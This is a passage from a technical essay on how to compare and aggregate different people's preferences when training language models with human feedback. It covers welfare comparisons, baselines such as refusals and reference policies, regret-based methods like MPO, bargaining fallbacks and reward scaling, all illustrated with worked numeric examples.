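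The same mistake is easy to make with reward models. A developer might train one network that takes a description of the annotator as an extra input, and compare its outputs for different annotators. Even if the network predicts everyone's choices perfectly, a higher output for one annotator than for another is no evidence that the first is better off, because the description of the annotator plays the same role as age in Broome's formulas.

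Hausman (1995) argues in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that a preference for being one person rather than another doesn't determine which of them is better off. Someone might prefer to be Jill rather than Ira because Jill's life is nobler, while thinking that Ira is better off. And if someone prefers to be Ira because they think he is better off, the belief explains the preference, so the preference can't be what makes the belief true.

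### Comparisons as ethical choices

Peter Hammond accepted that comparisons of welfare between people are value judgements, and in a 1991 survey he argued that they should express the choices of an ethical decision-maker. On this view, to judge that an extra hour of help does more for Ben than for Ana is to judge that, other things equal, Ben should get the hour. An advantage of this view is that it doesn't require access to anyone's mind. A developer who picks one response for two people who disagree is making an ethical choice anyway, and the numbers only need to make that choice consistent with other such choices.

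Hammond's view is somewhat circular. An egalitarian developer wants to identify the fair response by finding out who is worst off, but if "worst off" already means "has the strongest claim", the comparison presupposes part of the answer. I don't think this makes the view useless, since a judgement about an easy case can fix the scale for harder ones.

If people agree that getting no answer to an urgent medical question would be equally bad for Ana and Ben, that judgement can anchor comparisons they are unsure about. But people's ethical judgements also conflict, and the view does not determine whose judgement should prevail.

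### Preference satisfaction taken literally

Rewards learned from comparisons measure how highly a response ranks among a party's preferences. Hausman asks what follows if welfare is only preference satisfaction, meaning that a life goes well to the extent that the world is as the person prefers, however they feel about it.

Suppose we know only how Ira and Jill each rank the possibilities. If both have their favourite, their preferences are equally well satisfied, and the same is true if both have their least favourite. Between those extremes, we would have to show that Ira is higher in his ranking than Jill is in hers. Counting the options above and below doesn't help, because we can divide the options as finely as we like. Knowing the sizes of the gaps between options helps only if each person's scale has a top and a bottom. In that case, Hausman argues, the theory permits only one method: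 scoring everyone's worst conceivable outcome 0 and their best 1. If Ira and Jill are both at the bottom, neither has any preference satisfied, so neither's preferences can be better satisfied than the other's.

Hausman does not recommend the result, because it counts people who are good at imagining bliss as worse off than people with modest imaginations in the same position. A lawyer who knows what an excellent contract looks like would count as worse served by a mediocre draft than a client who can't picture a better one, and max-min would give the lawyer priority. Hausman concludes that welfare must be something other than preference satisfaction, because morality needs acceptable comparisons and preference satisfaction can't supply them.

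Weintraub (1996), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, replies that Hausman's arguments for the 0-to-1 method fail, and that Hausman's demand for acceptable comparisons would also undermine other plausible accounts of the good. If Weintraub is right about the second point, a developer who switches from preferences to another measure, such as happiness, may face the same difficulty. Still, anyone who rejects the 0-to-1 method has to explain what else the scale measures, and can't get that explanation from comparisons between responses.

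### Comparing resources instead of satisfaction

In 1978, Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proposed comparing people by the fraction of society's total resources that each would find exactly as good as what they have. A person with a smaller fraction counts as worse off. The method uses only each person's own judgements of which options are equally good, so stretching or shifting anyone's reward scale doesn't change the result.

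Suppose Ana and Ben share 12 sacks of grain and 12 jars of oil. Ana always values one jar as much as two sacks, and Ben always values one sack as much as two jars. Ana has 3 sacks and 9 jars, which are worth 21 sacks to her, out of 36 for the whole stock, so her fraction is 7/12. Ben has 9 sacks and 3 jars, and his fraction is also 7/12 by the same reasoning. Giving Ana all the oil and Ben all the grain would raise both fractions to 2/3.

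The answer depends on using the two goods in equal amounts as the yardstick. With the original division, other yardsticks give different answers:

| Yardstick | Ana's holdings are as good as | Ben's holdings are as good as | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain and oil in equal amounts | 7/12 of the stock | 7/12 of the stock | Neither |
| Grain only | 21 sacks | 10.5 sacks | Ben |
| Oil only | 10.5 jars | 21 jars | Ana |

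Everyone's preferences and holdings are the same in every row. Choosing grain as the measure favours Ben's claim because he likes grain, so a small amount is worth as much to him as what he has. For an assistant, the measure might be money or minutes with a human expert, and a similar reversal could occur between people who value them differently.

Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, argues that this approach still compares people. The paper quotes a 2011 book in which Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet describe their version as constructing "well-being indices out of ordinal and noncomparable preferences". That describes the inputs accurately, but the method gives up Arrow's independence condition, because ranking two divisions of the grain and oil requires knowing how people rank them against other bundles. Baccelli argues that dropping independence helps only because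 it lets a rule compare something else about people. This method compares fractions of the stock, while a Borda count compares the number of options that each person ranks below a given one.

Fleurbaey and Hammond remarked in 2004 that it may not be very profound to say that social choice needs comparisons "of something", since even picking a dictator requires a comparison. Baccelli thinks they concede too much. The rules that seem to avoid comparison all depend on particular personal data, and we can ask whether those data are a fair basis for deciding whose interests come first. Even the Nash product compares people's percentage gains and losses.

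The resource approach therefore makes the comparison depend on the choice of yardstick. This is better in one respect, because people can inspect and dispute a yardstick more easily than a hidden offset between two reward models. But if Ben is in constant pain and Ana is not, the approach still counts them as equally well off, at 7/12 each, unless the yardstick takes health into account. Someone who thinks society owes people fair shares may accept this, but someone who wants to help whoever is suffering most will not.

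### Whose comparisons set the anchor

People can still disagree about who is worse off under each of these approaches, so a developer may want to ask a panel and combine its answers. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, studied how to combine conflicting comparisons into a single set. If each judge can compare both levels and differences but nothing more, then under mild conditions one judge's comparisons must always prevail. Arrow's problem arises again among the judges, because each judge puts Ana and Ben on a common scale but nothing relates one judge's scale to another's.

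When we average judges' scores, who seems worse off can depend on the scale each judge uses. Suppose one judge places Ana at 1 and Ben at 4, and another places Ana at 3 and Ben at 1. The averages are 2 for Ana and 2.5 for Ben, so Ana seems worse off. If we multiply the second judge's numbers by ten, that judge's comparisons stay the same, but the averages become 15.5 for Ana and 7 for Ben, so Ben seems worse off.

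Roberts found a way out when the judges' numbers have a meaningful zero, so that ratios between them carry information. The combined value must then take the Cobb–Douglas form, a product in which each judge's number has a fixed power as its weight:

$$u_i=\prod_k \big(u_i^{(k)}\big)^{w_k},$$

where $u_i^{(k)}$ is judge $k$'s value for party $i$. With equal weights of 1, Ana scores 3 and Ben 4, and multiplying the second judge's numbers by ten gives 30 and 40, which leaves Ana worse off as before. The zero matters, however. Adding 10 to both of the first judge's numbers changes the products to 33 for Ana and 14 for Ben.

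So a developer cannot treat a panel's average as a neutral anchor. The developer could instead let a single person or body set the anchor and say openly who it is. Alternatively, the panel could agree on a zero and then argue about the weights. The panel could also agree beforehand on the values of two reference situations, which would fix each judge's zero and unit and make averaging meaningful. That agreement would itself be an interpersonal comparison, however.

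Greaves and Lederman examine Matthew Adler's more cautious rule for extended preferences, which counts one position as at least as good as another only if everyone's extended preferences agree that it is. With realistic disagreement, most positions become incomparable, and there may be no identifiable worst-off party to apply max-min to. They recommend looking for rules that violate independence instead, though they think the extended-preference programme fails for other reasons.

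### What an annotator's rating stands for

In preference training, the numbers being compared often don't concern the welfare of the people who supply them, though everything above assumes they do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators can play. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may exercise authority, like a small legislature whose decisions the developer has reason to follow even when the developer disagrees.

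Coyne finds all three in practice. OpenAI's researchers described their 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, as aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose annotators partly for agreeing with their labels. In work from the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne reads as gathering evidence.

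Egalitarian aggregation of welfare needs ratings that measure how well a response serves the rater, and none of these roles provides them. Disagreement also means something different in each role. If annotators are standing in for the designers, a low rating may come from someone who misread the guidelines, and max-min would let that person decide the outcome. If they are judging whether a medication dose is correct, max-min would give a veto to the most mistaken annotator, when the developer should be weighing the annotators' reliability. If they are reporting community standards, a low rating describes other people's reactions, and the annotator who gives the lowest rating need not be worse off than anyone else.

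Authority comes closer, because the annotators' standing depends on whom they represent. Coyne classes a 2024 training method under authority; the method gives priority to groups with worse cumulative loss. A developer could defend max-min here as a procedure that protects minorities, but the defence would have to rest on the fairness of the procedure, because votes don't measure how much voters stand to gain or lose.

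Instructions often leave the annotator's role unclear. Coyne cites the InstructGPT instruction to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One annotator could read this as a question about company policy and another as a question about their own values. No anchor can repair the resulting data, because shifting and stretching can align two scales that measure the same thing, but not a scale of personal benefit with a scale of factual accuracy.

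A developer who wants egalitarian aggregation should therefore ask people how well each answer to their own questions served them. The developer should not discard raters for disagreeing, because their interests may really differ. Accuracy needs separate treatment, since a patient may be delighted with a reassuring answer that gives the wrong dose. Coyne recommends separate pipelines for separate qualities. Experts could then judge the dose, and the developer could apply the max-min rule to the ratings of personal benefit. Coyne acknowledges that how to weigh one pipeline against another remains an open question.

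### Rules that need no welfare comparison

A developer who finds none of these grounds convincing can use a voting rule. One of the best behaved is maximal lotteries, which chooses a response at random with carefully selected probabilities. Let $m(y,y')$ be the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$ minus the share who prefer $y'$ to $y$. A lottery $p$ is maximal if

$$\sum_{y,y'}p(y)\,q(y')\,m(y,y')\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every other lottery } q,$$

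so that no other lottery has a majority advantage over it on average. If one response beats every other by majority, the rule always picks it. If three equal groups rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each response loses to another by two to one, and the rule gives each a probability of one third.

Brandt's *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* compares voting rules and shows that maximal lotteries avoid several paradoxes that affect the Borda count. In one of these, a response loses even though a majority ranks it first. Brandt also shows that Arrow's impossibility theorem becomes a characterisation of maximal lotteries in a setting that allows lotteries. To use maximal lotteries, the developer needs only the direction of each person's preferences, not a zero or a unit.

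For an egalitarian, that is also the rule's flaw. If Ana and Ben are the only two people, every pair of responses ties and every lottery is maximal, so the rule does not favour the compromise B. If instead 60 people share Ana's preferences and 40 share Ben's, A beats both alternatives and the rule always chooses it, giving the 40 their least favourite response. Coyne's term for neglecting minority preferences where they matter ethically is "majoritarian collapse". The rule would still choose A if A seriously harmed the 40 and were only slightly better than B for the 60, because everyone's preference order would be the same.

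## Set the zero with a reference response or policy

D'Aspremont and Gevers proved that the sum rule is the only impartial option when each party's zero is arbitrary. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for language models. Under mild conditions, a rule can only be a weighted sum, perhaps with a constant added, if it scores each response using only the parties' rewards for that response and ranks responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons.

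An egalitarian developer can remove the unknown offset if they score a response by how much better it is for Ana than some fixed alternative, called the baseline. The offset is in both of Ana's rewards, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Shirali and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply to the Borda count for a similar reason: a response's score depends on the responses it competes with. They say this dependence makes the results change with the mix of responses in the dataset, a risk that a fixed baseline avoids.

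### The general form

Let $\mu$ be the baseline, written as a policy. It may give one particular response every time or choose among many. The anchored reward is

$$\tilde r_i(x,y)=r_i(x,y)-\sum_{y'}\mu(y'\mid x)\,r_i(x,y')+g_i(x).$$

The sum is the value of $\mu$ on party $i$'s own scale, and $g_i(x)$ is the value the developer assigns to $\mu$ on the common scale. Adding $c_i(x)$ to all of party $i$'s rewards changes the first term and the sum by the same amount, so $\tilde r_i$ does not change.

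The notation comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from an expert's behaviour. There too, the data leave the rewards partly undetermined. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition as $(\mu r)(s)=g(s)$, where $s$ is the situation and $\mu$ is the anchor policy. In a classic model of when to replace bus engines, $\mu$ always takes one fixed action, whose reward is zero. If $\mu$ gives every action the same probability and $g$ is zero, the rewards in each situation add up to zero. In medicine, $\mu$ can be standard care, and $g$ can come from records of patient outcomes. The anchor policy is separate from the reference policy in the training objective, though a developer may use the same model for both.

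With several parties, setting $g_i(x)=0$ for everyone amounts to claiming that $\mu$ leaves them all equally well off.

A mistake about the baseline spreads to all the other rewards. In Hao and colleagues' experiments with a sepsis treatment simulator, the baseline was no treatment. Two of their estimators had similar errors overall but very different errors for that action. One had a mean squared error of 489.2 in the estimated values for no treatment and an error of 18.62 in the recovered rewards, while the other had errors of 121.8 and 4.76. Such a mistake shifts all of a party's rewards together, which can mislead max-min.

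### Compare responses with a refusal

The most direct baseline is a refusal, $y_0$, such as "I can't answer that". To find its place on each party's scale, the developer includes it among the responses that annotators compare. If everyone chooses with the same noise, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the results into gains:

$$r_i(x,y)-r_i(x,y_0)=\ln\frac{P_i(y\succ y_0\mid x)}{1-P_i(y\succ y_0\mid x)}.$$

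If Ana prefers response A to the refusal 95 per cent of the time and Ben 73 per cent, A is worth 3 to her and 1 to him. For a single prompt, max-min then chooses the response whose lowest win rate against the refusal among the people is highest. Ana and Ben each prefer B to the refusal 88 per cent of the time, while Ana prefers C to it 73 per cent of the time and Ben 97 per cent, so the rule picks B.

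The estimate is poor when a response almost always wins. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.23 for a true gain of 1 and 0.47 for a gain of 3. For a gain of 5, the refusal has about an even chance of losing all 100, which would make the estimated gain infinite. Adding a mediocre response halfway between the two helps, since 50 comparisons for each gap of 2.5 give a standard error of about 0.76 for the total.

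In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) combine a reward model for helpfulness with one for harmlessness, so they aggregate across qualities instead of people. They set the zero for harmlessness at variations of "I can't answer that". A refusal is a demanding baseline for harmlessness but too low a bar for helpfulness, so for helpfulness they sample 64 responses to each prompt from the reference policy and set the zero at the 85th percentile of their rewards.

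They then add up $\ln\sigma(r_i-r_i^{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the two qualities, where $r_i^{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reward at the zero. If the two judgements are independent, this sum is the logarithm of the probability that a response beats both references. Suppose one response beats each reference 90 per cent of the time, and another beats them 45 and 99 per cent of the time. Their total reward gains are equal, but the first beats both references with probability 81 per cent and the second with probability 45 per cent, so the more even response scores higher. An extra unit of reward adds nearly one unit to the sum when a quality is well below its zero, but very little when it is well above, so moving a zero changes which quality gets priority.

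A refusal fixes a common zero only if it is equally bad for everyone. Suppose the prompt is about a rash, and Ana has a doctor she can call but Ben doesn't. On a scale of how well off they are, a refusal might leave Ana at 0 and Ben at −3. Adding their gains from A, B and C then puts Ana at 3, 2 and 1, and Ben at −2, −1 and 0.5. Max-min picks C on these levels but B on the gains alone. More comparisons with the refusal would not reveal the mistake.

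### Baselines taken from the model

A baseline can also come from the set of responses the model could write. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues considered maximising the product of $r_i-\min r_i$, which measures each party's gain over its worst response. An unwanted response can then change the outcome, as response D did earlier. The problem is severe for a language model, because the possible responses include any string of text, and the worst ones are gibberish that no annotator has judged.

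The current model's reply is easier to defend, because it is what people get if the developer changes nothing. But models usually generate text partly at random, so a single reply may happen to suit Ben unusually well. The average reward under the reference policy, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,r_i(x,y)$, does not depend on which reply is drawn.

The developer has to subtract the reference value from each party's reward before combining the rewards. Park and colleagues subtract the reference policy's value after merging everyone's rewards into one, which, for any given rewards, lowers every policy's score by the same amount. This helps their method guard against uncertain reward estimates but doesn't change the offsets between parties.

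Subtracting an average can also discard real information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this in *Poolwise*, across prompts instead of parties. They took 378 prompts with four responses each and used each of six reward models to select the best 30 per cent of the whole pool. People had rated the responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The responses selected by raw scores had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting the average score of twelve reference responses to the same prompt from each score kept the order within each prompt the same, but lowered the average rating of the selection for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

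The loss arose because the subtraction hid that some prompts had better responses than others, so the selection moved from prompts with good responses towards prompts with poor ones. If the same subtraction were applied to parties, it would hide that the reference policy serves one of them badly, which is what an egalitarian most wants to know. The size of the loss also depended on which language model had written the references. Using only the six responses from a Qwen model lowered the average rating by a further 0.03 to 0.09 points, while using only the six from a Llama model changed it by between −0.04 and +0.04.

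With the original rewards for Ana (2, 1 and 0) and Ben (0, 1 and 2.5), the baselines compare as follows. Ana's gain is listed first, then Ben's.

| Baseline | Its value (Ana, Ben) | Gains from A | Gains from B | Gains from C | Max-min picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −1, −1 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 3.5 | B |
| Each person's worst response | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 2.5 | B |
| Current reply is A | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | −2, 2.5 | A |
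| Current reply is C | 0, 2.5 | 2, −2.5 | 1, −1.5 | 0, 0 | C |
| Average, all three equally likely | 1, 1.17 | 1, −1.17 | 0, −0.17 | −1, 1.33 | B |
| Average, A 80% of the time, B and C 10% each | 1.7, 0.35 | 0.3, −0.35 | −0.7, 0.65 | −1.7, 2.15 | A |
| Each person's best response | 2, 2.5 | 0, −2.5 | −1, −1.5 | −2, 0 | B |

The choice moves away from B only when the two people's baselines differ by more than one unit, as with any shift of one scale against the other. If a model already favours Ana, her baseline is high, so her gains look small and the rule keeps favouring her.

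### A constant that hides a baseline

Some methods contain a baseline without naming one. Zhong and colleagues write each party's reward as

$$r_i(x,y)=\theta_i^{\top}\phi(x,y)+C_0,$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers that a pretrained model produces for the prompt and response, and $\theta_i$ holds the weights party $i$ gives to them. The constant $C_0$ is the same for all parties. The method limits the length of $\theta_i$ to $B$ and that of $\phi$ to $L$, so the product of the two lies between $-BL$ and $BL$. Requiring $C_0>BL$ then keeps every reward positive, as the Nash product rule needs.

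This is the constant mentioned earlier, which no comparison can reveal but which may change the chosen policy, and Zhong and colleagues make their guarantees conditional on its value. The example shows how it can matter. With $C_0$ added to the original rewards, the products for A, B and C are

$$C_0^2+2C_0,\qquad C_0^2+2C_0+1,\qquad C_0^2+2.5\,C_0.$$

B has the largest product when $C_0$ is below 2, and C does when $C_0$ is above 2. If the weighted features produce exactly the original rewards, $BL$ must be at least 2.5, because Ben's reward for C is that large. The condition $C_0>BL$ then makes $C_0$ greater than 2.5, so the product rule picks C, as the sum rule does, instead of the compromise B.

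The constant $C_0$ does not affect the max-min choice, because it raises every party's rewards equally. But the choice does depend on the formula having no separate constant for each party. Without such constants, a response whose features were all zero would be worth exactly $C_0$ to everyone, so it acts as the reference response, even if no actual text has those features. Adding a fixed vector $v$ to every response's features would leave all comparisons unchanged, because they depend on differences between features, but it would raise party $i$'s rewards by $\theta_i^{\top}v$, which is different for each party. Subtracting the dataset's average feature vector, a routine preprocessing step, would make the average response worth the same to everyone and so determine who counts as worst off.

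### Each party's own best policy

The baselines so far mostly measure how far a party has risen. A developer can instead measure how far each party is from the best policy for that party alone. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) use this kind of baseline in *MPO*, although they introduce it as a way to normalise rewards. Their method, Mixing Preference Optimization, combines several policies, each trained for one party, into a single policy. They worry that max-min will ignore a party whose rewards are higher than another's for every response. Chakraborty and colleagues' *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) has this weakness because its objective subtracts no baseline.

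MPO replaces each reward with

$$\hat r_i(x,y)=r_i(x,y)-\tau\ln Z_i(x),\qquad Z_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[e^{\,r_i(x,y')/\tau}\big],$$

where $\tau$ is the weight on the KL penalty (MPO's authors call it $\beta$). To see what the subtracted term measures, let $J_i(\pi)$ be the training objective for party $i$ alone, including the KL penalty. The best policy for party $i$ is $\pi_i=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r_i/\tau}/Z_i$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

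$$r_i(x,y)=\tau\ln\frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\tau\ln Z_i(x).$$

Substituting this into $J_i(\pi)$ makes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel, and leaves

$$J_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\tau\ln Z_i(x)\big]-\tau\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_i(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two policies are the same. The first term is therefore the highest value party $i$ can attain, $J_i^*$, and it is the average over prompts of what MPO subtracts. Since the KL penalty is the same for all parties, MPO's max-min objective becomes

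$$\max_\pi\min_i\big[J_i(\pi)-J_i^*\big]=-\min_\pi\max_i\big[J_i^*-J_i(\pi)\big].$$

MPO thus minimizes the largest shortfall from any party's own optimum. Each party's shortfall is $\tau$ times the average divergence between the shared policy and that party's best policy, so MPO searches for a policy that is not too far from any party's best.

For Ana and Ben, suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability and $\tau=1$. MPO subtracts 1.31 from Ana's rewards and 1.67 from Ben's, and the resulting policy gives A 31 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 39 per cent. This leaves each of them 0.40 short of their optimum. Adding 2 to Ben's rewards or 3 to Ana's doesn't change this policy. Without the subtraction, the same objective gives A 38 per cent of the time on the original rewards, but it adopts Ana's best policy when 2 is added to Ben's rewards and Ben's best policy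 when 3 is added to Ana's. The subtraction doesn't fix the unit of each person's rewards, so doubling all of Ben's raises the share of C under MPO from 39 to 55 per cent.

To support their claim that their normalised rewards are on a shared scale, Wang, Gui and colleagues state that, for any two parties and any prompt, some response has a normalised reward for one party that lies between the other party's lowest and highest. Their proof relies on the fact that the average of $e^{\hat r_i/\tau}$ under the reference policy is exactly 1 for every party. These averages could not be equal if all of one party's normalised rewards were lower than all of another's.

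That is slightly weaker than the proposition. Suppose $\tau=1$ and there are two equally likely responses. Ana is indifferent between them, while Ben values them at 1 and 0. Ana's normalised rewards are both 0 and Ben's are 0.38 and −0.62, so both of his fall outside her range.

Even where the proposition holds, overlap is easy to achieve. Subtracting any number between a party's lowest and highest rewards makes its scale run from below zero to above it, and any two such scales overlap. The proof does not show whether a reward of zero is equally good for Ana and Ben.

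This baseline has to be justified on ethical grounds instead. One argument is that a developer should judge itself by what it could have done for each party. Economists call the shortfall regret, and other methods for language models use it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes MinMax-DPO, which estimates what types of preference exist, then chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret across them. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people giving feedback already compare a response with the best one they can imagine. That may be right, but comparison data can't confirm it, because if Ana judges two responses against the same imagined ideal, the ideal cancels out of her choice between them.

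Regret can also make badly served people look well served. Suppose Ben speaks a language the model handles poorly, so even a policy trained only for him gives poor answers. His best attainable value is low and his shortfall from it is small, so the rule will give priority to parties whose answers could improve much more. A developer who wants to help the people with the worst answers needs a different baseline.

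Pooling people into broad parties can also hide harm to a group within them. *Leave No One Undermined* (2025), which studies how a planner should assign a treatment, gives an example with two groups. The treatment helps the combined population on average but badly hurts one group. If the planner pools the groups and measures regret against what is best for the combined population, treating everyone produces zero regret for both groups.

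Regret also doesn't protect a party from ending up worse off than before. Wang, Gui and colleagues trained a model for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the reference model. With a weak KL penalty, the MPO policy won 53.1 per cent of the comparisons on harmlessness and 54.1 per cent on humour, but only 46.3 per cent on helpfulness. This was still the highest minimum among the methods they tested; MaxMin-RLHF's was 44.6 per cent. But a party that cared only about helpfulness would have done slightly better with the reference model. With a stronger penalty, MPO won more than half the comparisons on all three.

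### Bargaining and the pull of the status quo

In the theory of bargaining, the baseline is called a disagreement point, and it consists of what each side gets if the talks fail. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) carries the idea over to training with several objectives, where the disagreement point is a fallback for each party that the designer "usually leaves implicit". The egalitarian solution equalises the parties' gains over their fallbacks where it can, and the Nash solution is the product rule. (A further solution, due to Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, also uses the most that each side could hope for.)

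In one of its examples, two people divide a pie. The first values a share $x$ at $x$, the second values the remainder at $\sqrt{1-x}$, and both get nothing if they disagree. The Nash solution maximises $x\sqrt{1-x}$ and gives the first person two thirds of the pie. The egalitarian solution sets $x=\sqrt{1-x}$ and gives her about 62 per cent. If the second person has another offer worth 0.5 to him, the egalitarian solution sets $x=\sqrt{1-x}-0.5$, and the first person's share drops to 32 per cent.

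That is a plausible prediction about a negotiation, where a good alternative gives a person power. It is an odd account of fairness, because the person with the better alternative counts as having gained less and so receives more. A developer who measured each user's gain over the help available elsewhere would give priority to people who can afford professional advice.

*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) sets the fallback at a non-cooperative equilibrium, where no objective can improve by changing only its own part of the problem. The designer then doesn't have to choose the fallback, but objectives that do well in the non-cooperative phase start the bargaining with an advantage.

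Gain-based rules also tend to keep the baseline. A policy is efficient if any change that helps one party hurts another. If the baseline is efficient, every alternative that helps someone gives somebody else a loss, so its smallest gain is negative. Keeping the baseline gives everyone a gain of zero, so max-min on gains returns any efficient baseline. In the table, the rule keeps A if the current reply is A and C if the current reply is C, and in each case one person keeps their favourite while the other keeps their least favourite. Allowing random choices doesn't help, because any probability given to another response would be a loss for the person who now has their favourite. The rule would also keep B as a baseline if the developer had to give a single response, although the random mix of A and C described earlier would be slightly better for both people.

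This bias comes from the rule, so even perfect training would not remove it. Training can add a second kind of inertia. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) describes optimisation getting stuck at a cautious compromise because reaching a better policy means first passing through policies that are worse for one objective. Allowing temporary losses can solve that problem, but it doesn't help Ben if the rule counts his bad starting point as zero.

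### When the starting point is unfair

Even when everyone can gain, equal gains from an unequal start preserve the inequality. Suppose the current model leaves Ana at 6 and Ben at 2 on a trustworthy scale. A first new policy would take them to 7 and 3, and a second to 6.5 and 5. The smallest gain is 1 under the first policy and 0.5 under the second, so max-min on gains picks the first and keeps the gap at 4. Max-min on levels picks the second, which narrows the gap to 1.5. Nobody loses under either policy, so protecting people from losses can't justify choosing the first.

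A defender of measuring gains can reply that a developer is responsible for the benefits its assistant adds, not for how well off people already were. This argument has some force when the baseline is a refusal, because everything above the refusal is the assistant's contribution. It is much weaker when the baseline is the current model, because if that model serves Ben badly, the developer created the inequality that the baseline treats as neutral.

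The general formula can fix this because $g_i(x)$ doesn't have to be zero. If the developer has separate evidence that the current model leaves Ana at 6 and Ben at 2, it can add these values back after subtracting the baseline. The baseline then links the two scales without implying that Ana and Ben start level. The evidence could be how often each group of users finishes the task they came with, similar to the patient outcomes in Hao and colleagues' example of standard care. The developer would still get the differences between responses from the comparisons, and would use the outcomes to set the level.

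Another remedy is to drop the baseline and use an absolute zero, such as the point at which a response becomes acceptable. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which each training example has a label stating whether the response is good. A reward model fitted to such labels estimates

$$r_i(x,y)=\ln\frac{P_i(\text{good}\mid x,y)}{1-P_i(\text{good}\mid x,y)},$$

which is zero when the party is as likely to call the response good as not. Adding a constant would now change the predicted labels, so the data determine the offset. This zero doesn't depend on which responses are in the dataset or on how the current model behaves. If all of Ben's options are unacceptable, all his rewards are negative, and the rule can recognise that he is badly served even when his best and worst options are close together.

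Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found evidence that absolute judgements carry information that comparisons lose. They trained matched reward models on human ratings, with and without a term that fitted each prompt's average rating. Leaving the term out slightly improved rankings within prompts. Their larger model put 76.1 per cent of pairs in the right order without the term and 75.3 per cent with it. But without the term, the responses selected across prompts had ratings 0.12 points lower. Assigning the averages to the wrong prompts did about as badly as leaving the term out, so the benefit came from fitting each prompt's actual average.

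A developer can also set a target for each party and measure how far a policy falls short. *Projection Optimization* (2025) chooses the policy whose average rewards are closest to a set of acceptable outcomes, and shows that a suitable target nearly reproduces the max-min result. The targets still have to be comparable across parties.

People also differ in what they find acceptable. Suppose Ana accepts anything worth at least 0.5 on her original scale, while Ben accepts only what is worth at least 2 on his. Measured from these thresholds, A, B and C are worth 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 to Ana, and −2, −1 and 0.5 to Ben. Max-min picks C, Ben's favourite. That is the right result if Ben's threshold is high because a mediocre answer would do him real harm, but if he merely has high standards, he gets priority over Ana just for being harder to please.

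## Set the unit

A zero fixes the point from which a developer counts Ana's and Ben's gains, but max-min also compares the sizes of those gains, so the unit must mean the same for both of them. If the unit makes one party's numbers too small, that party gets too little weight under the sum rule, but the effect under max-min depends on where the zero is.

### Which way a compressed scale pushes the choice

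Suppose the developer measures Ben with a unit four times too large, so all his numbers are a quarter of their proper size. The table gives Ana's number first, then Ben's.

| Zero | Ben's scale | A | B | C | Max-min picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | Correct | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 3.5 | B |
| No answer | Compressed | 3, 0.25 | 2, 0.5 | 1, 0.88 | C |
| Each person's best response | Correct | 0, −2.5 | −1, −1.5 | −2, 0 | B |
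| Each person's best response | Compressed | 0, −0.63 | −1, −0.38 | −2, 0 | A |

Compression moves all of Ben's numbers towards zero. If they are gains, he looks worse off than he is, and the rule picks his favourite. The rule picks Ana's favourite if they are losses, because he then looks better off. *PEBS* (2026) notes that some annotators compress a 0–100 scale and others stretch it, but nobody can tell whom this favours under max-min without knowing where zero is.

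Small errors in the length of Ben's scale don't change the choice in this example. If rewards are measured from no answer, the rule picks B as long as Ben's scale is between 0.5 and 2 times its proper length. If they are measured from each person's best response, the range is 0.4 to 1.33 times.

All four of the methods below divide a party's distance from its zero $z_i$ by some length $L_i$ on its own scale:

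$$\tilde r_i(y)=\frac{r_i(y)-z_i}{L_i}.$$

They differ in which length they treat as equal for everyone.

| Length $L_i$ | What counts as equal for everyone |
|---|---|
| Best response minus worst | The full range of what is on offer |
| Standard deviation of the rewards | The typical variation between responses |
| Spread of the choice noise | A difference that a person can just detect |
| Good reference minus bad reference | The step between two fixed outcomes |

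### The same range for everyone

The simplest method puts each party's worst response at 0 and its best at 1. Hausman argued that a pure preference-satisfaction theory permits only this method, though he meant the worst and best conceivable outcomes, not the worst and best available. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) add up the scaled values and prove that weakened versions of Arrow's axioms, applied to preferences over lotteries, lead only to this rule. In *On relative egalitarianism*, Sprumont (2013) applies leximin to the same scaled values and gives axioms for doing so.

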